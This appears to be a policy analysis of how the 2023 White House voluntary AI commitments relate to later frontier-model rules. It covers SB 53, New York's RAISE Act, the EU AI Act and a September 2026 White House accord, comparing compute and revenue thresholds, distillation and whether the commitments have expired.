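The first version of New York's RAISE Act applied to models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million in compute, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. It also applied to smaller models that a developer distilled from one of these, if their own compute cost more than $5 million. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) describes a final version that uses California's model definition instead and has no distillation rule. That rule would have dealt with one of the largest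 exemptions in the 2023 commitments, the one for small models that companies make from larger ones.

### The revenue test

California and New York apply the compute test, then divide developers by revenue. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes that most of SB 53's obligations apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Only they must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Smaller developers above the compute threshold have lighter duties, including a high-level transparency report for each new model.

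The test is easy to apply, and it spares universities and young companies from running a compliance department. But it measures the company instead of the model. If a start-up and Google each released an identical model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, Google would have to explain how it had assessed the risk of a catastrophe and the start-up would not. An AI start-up can also raise billions from investors and train a very large model before it earns much from customers.

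Revenue alone doesn't bring a company within either law. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers under New York's law. Several of the 2023 signatories mainly do that kind of work.

### One model under every test

Suppose one of the seven original signatories, a company with several billion dollars in revenue, releases a mid-sized model in November 2026. The company trained it from scratch with 4 × 10²⁵ operations. The model scores 150 on the ECI, the same as GPT-5, while the company's best model scores 160 and the industry's best scores 165. Apart from GPT-5's score, these figures are invented.

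| Test | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| July text, fixed reading | In | 24 points above GPT-4 |
| July text, moving reading | Out | 15 points below the industry's best |
| Frontier Model Forum | Out | It exceeds nothing at the frontier |
| Executive Order 14110, if it were still in force | Out | 40% of the compute threshold |
| Seoul commitments | Out | 15 points is too far behind to be a match |
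| EU AI Act | In, unless the company successfully contests it | Four times the compute threshold |
| SB 53 | Out | 40% of the compute threshold |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Out | 40% of the compute threshold |

If the model in the example scored 165, it would tie with the industry's best, and the Seoul commitments would cover it. The July text still would not cover it on the moving reading. SB 53 would still exempt it, because a higher score doesn't change its training compute.

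Coverage also depends on how the company made the model, even though users might notice no difference. If it had fine-tuned a larger model that took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train, SB 53 would cover the result, because the law counts the original training run as well as later modifications. If it had instead distilled its model from that larger one, SB 53 would probably not count the larger model's training, and the release would be exempt. New York's original rule would have covered the distilled model.

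Outsiders usually lack the training compute figure they need to tell whether a released model counts as a frontier model. Whether GPT-5.5 Instant was one under SB 53, for example, depends on its training compute and on how OpenAI derived the model, and OpenAI does not appear to have published either.

### Have the 2023 commitments expired?

The wording on expiry does not specify whose regulations count. The White House negotiated the commitments while Biden was promising to work on legislation, so the drafters probably had federal rules in mind. Congress has not passed a general law on frontier models, and *The Great American AI Act*, from the U.S. House, was still a discussion draft in June 2026. If only federal rules count, the commitments remain in force, however closely a state or European law resembles them.

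A company could reply that the wording includes neither "federal" nor "American", and that a California statute with fines is a regulation in any ordinary sense. This argument is fair, and it is stronger for California's law than for Europe's, because it would be strange for a law that mainly protects Europeans to end a promise to the American public.

Biden's executive order offers some evidence of how the White House understood the wording. From October 2023, the order required developers above its threshold to give the federal government their red-teaming results and details of how they protected model weights. The White House evidently thought the commitments were still in force despite these requirements, because it presented Apple's signature in July 2024 as a new commitment. Wang and colleagues note that the commitments also outlasted the order.

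It is also unclear whether the eight commitments expire together or one at a time. The companies made a single statement about all of them, which suggests that they expire together. In that case, the laws would have to cover substantially everything in the commitments, including research on societal risks and help with problems such as climate change, and they clearly don't. A company could more plausibly argue that each commitment ends when a law replaces it. The table below applies that approach to the five commitments that the scope clause limits.

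| Commitment | Large developers, December 2026 | Signatories below the thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Required in the EU; California requires only an account of how the company assesses catastrophic risk | No equivalent |
| Weight security | Required in the EU; California requires a published description | No equivalent |
| Vulnerability reporting | No equivalent | No equivalent |
| Labelling | Rules in the EU and California | Mostly the same rules, since they don't depend on a model's power |
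| Public reports | Required in California when the model is released | No equivalent public safety report |

The table omits New York because its RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

### The largest developers

The EU AI Act comes closest to replacing the red-teaming commitment, since it requires adversarial testing of models with systemic risk. SB 53 is looser because, according to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill, it sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks. The analysis describes these as risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Bias and other societal harms, one of the five areas in the 2023 commitment, fall well below that level.

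California requires a large developer to describe how it protects unreleased weights but does not prescribe the methods. The 2023 commitment was more specific about access and insider threats. California also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but in the list given by Mayer Brown (2025), the theft of a frontier model's weights counts as one only if it "results in death or bodily injury". Theft by a foreign government would therefore not fall under that item if nobody was hurt.

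OpenAI's published practices go further than California requires. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* lists encryption, continuous monitoring and a rule that more than one person must approve access to weights. OpenAI wrote the document to meet its obligations under both SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models.

Neither California nor the EU has replaced the vulnerability commitment. SB 53 protects employees who raise concerns and requires companies to give them anonymous reporting channels, but the 2023 commitment was about reports from outsiders. In its April 2025 report under the G7 scheme, OpenAI described a bounty programme run through Bugcrowd and said it encouraged security researchers to test its systems in good faith. OpenAI does this voluntarily, so the 2023 commitment remains the closest thing to an obligation.

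Lawmakers have gone furthest on labelling, so the labelling commitment has the strongest case for having expired. The EU AI Act requires developers to mark generated text as well as images, sound and video, which closes the gap that Ee and O'Brien noticed in 2023. California's rules, which Lawfare mentions the state delayed until August 2026, cover images, video and audio from systems with more than a million monthly users. Neither law's labelling rules depend on how a system compares with the frontier, so the 2023 scope clause would exempt many systems that now have to label their output.

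Most of the disputes have been about the reporting commitment, and the state laws fix its worst defect by setting a deadline. California requires a developer to publish its transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model, and New York will have the same deadline. Google's three-week delay in reporting on Gemini 2.5 Pro would now break California's law if the model passed the compute threshold. California's penalty is up to $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

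But a report under SB 53 can omit subjects that the 2023 commitment included, such as the model's effects on fairness and bias. A company that treated the law as a full replacement could publish less than it promised in 2023. It seems that the law has replaced the commitment's timing and much of its content on catastrophic risks, but that the promise to report on societal risks still applies.

### The smaller signatories

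For a company below the thresholds, the 2023 commitments may be the only specific promise to test its models for dangerous abilities. The EU requires ordinary developers of general-purpose models to document them, mostly for regulators and business customers, but not to red-team them or publish the results.

The sensible reading is that each company's commitments last until regulations cover that company. The companies can hardly have meant the commitments to expire for everyone when SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The largest developers would then have exchanged a voluntary duty for a legal one, but a company such as Salesforce, if it has never trained a model with 10²⁶ operations, would have been released from its promises with nothing in their place.

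On that reading, the scope clause now matters most for the companies that attracted the least attention in 2023. It still determines which releases Cohere, IBM and Inflection must red-team and report on. The July baseline applies to Inflection, and the lower September baseline applies to Cohere and IBM.

### What the companies say now

No signatory seems to have announced that its commitments have expired. The closest to a withdrawal came in early 2025, soon after Trump took office. TechCrunch reported in March that Anthropic had removed the White House commitments from the section of its website that tracked its promises, a change noticed by the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies. Anthropic replied that it remained committed to them and would add a section showing where its work matched them. The Anthropic page that Wang and colleagues praised that summer listed every commitment.

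OpenAI has relied on the commitments selectively. In April 2025 it cited the scope clause when a journalist asked about GPT-4.1, which makes sense only if it thought the commitments were still in force. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* now defines the models it covers by the thresholds in SB 53 and the EU AI Act. The introduction lists several laws, standards and voluntary proposals that shaped the document, but not the 2023 commitments.

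OpenAI also has a separate Preparedness Framework, which doesn't depend on legal compute thresholds. The company uses it where its own practices go further than the law, so a model below 10²⁶ operations may still get internal tests for severe risks. OpenAI decides which of these models to test, much as it did under the 2023 limit. The governance framework mentions "any voluntary commitments" as a possible reason to report a safety incident to outsiders, but it doesn't name the commitments.

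### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI (now called SpaceXAI) signed a new voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. All of these companies except xAI had signed the 2023 commitments. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

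Under the one-page accord, each company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor to do the same, and put a board committee in charge. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document does not specify a testing method or create a common auditor. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

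The 2026 accord limits its coverage by company, not by model as the 2023 commitments did. The passage quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) applies to "every company that is training and deploying frontier models" and calls for each to monitor "its models". Read literally, this would extend the controls to a frontier company's smaller and cheaper models too, including ones like GPT-4.1.

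The accord also covers training, whereas the 2023 red-teaming commitment applied only to major public releases. None of the quoted provisions defines "frontier", so there is no test of power, compute or revenue, and nobody outside the companies to settle a borderline case. This may not matter much for the six signatories, since each has promised to apply the controls. It matters more for other companies, because Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) warns that customers, insurers and courts might in time treat the four layers as normal practice even for those that never signed. Those companies would need to know whether their models count as frontier.

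The accord would not have settled the disputes of 2025, because none of its four parts requires a company to publish anything. Auditors and internal teams report to the board. The accord also omits labelling and bounties, and its listed controls do not include protecting model weights.

The accord also cannot end the 2023 commitments, because it is not a regulation. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord includes no penalties and no federal agency to supervise the companies. The signatories suggested that it might make sense to turn the measures into law over time. If Congress did so, it would create the first federal rules that could plausibly replace part of the red-teaming commitment.

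The federal government has another voluntary arrangement, whose limit is harder to examine than the vague but public 2023 clause. An executive order of 2 June 2026 asks developers for a month of access to advanced models before they publish them, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). In August, officials discussed the rules with leading companies at the White House but kept them private, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). On 9 September, a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Without the text, a smaller developer can't tell whether its next model is advanced enough to qualify.

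On the day of the accord, Trump also ordered his science adviser to propose a legal definition of "super intelligence" within 60 days, which could clarify the position. Arnold & Porter explain that for now the term means the same as "artificial intelligence", and that only Congress can change the statutory definition, so the proposal would not by itself identify which models are at the frontier.

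The other step is an official list of the existing laws and regulations that apply to American AI companies. On 4 November Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and vice chair of the government's Super Intelligence Task Force, promised to publish it "in the next week or two" (The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*). The list would make it easier to argue about which regulations cover the same issues as the 2023 commitments, but each company would have to say whether it still considers itself bound by those commitments.
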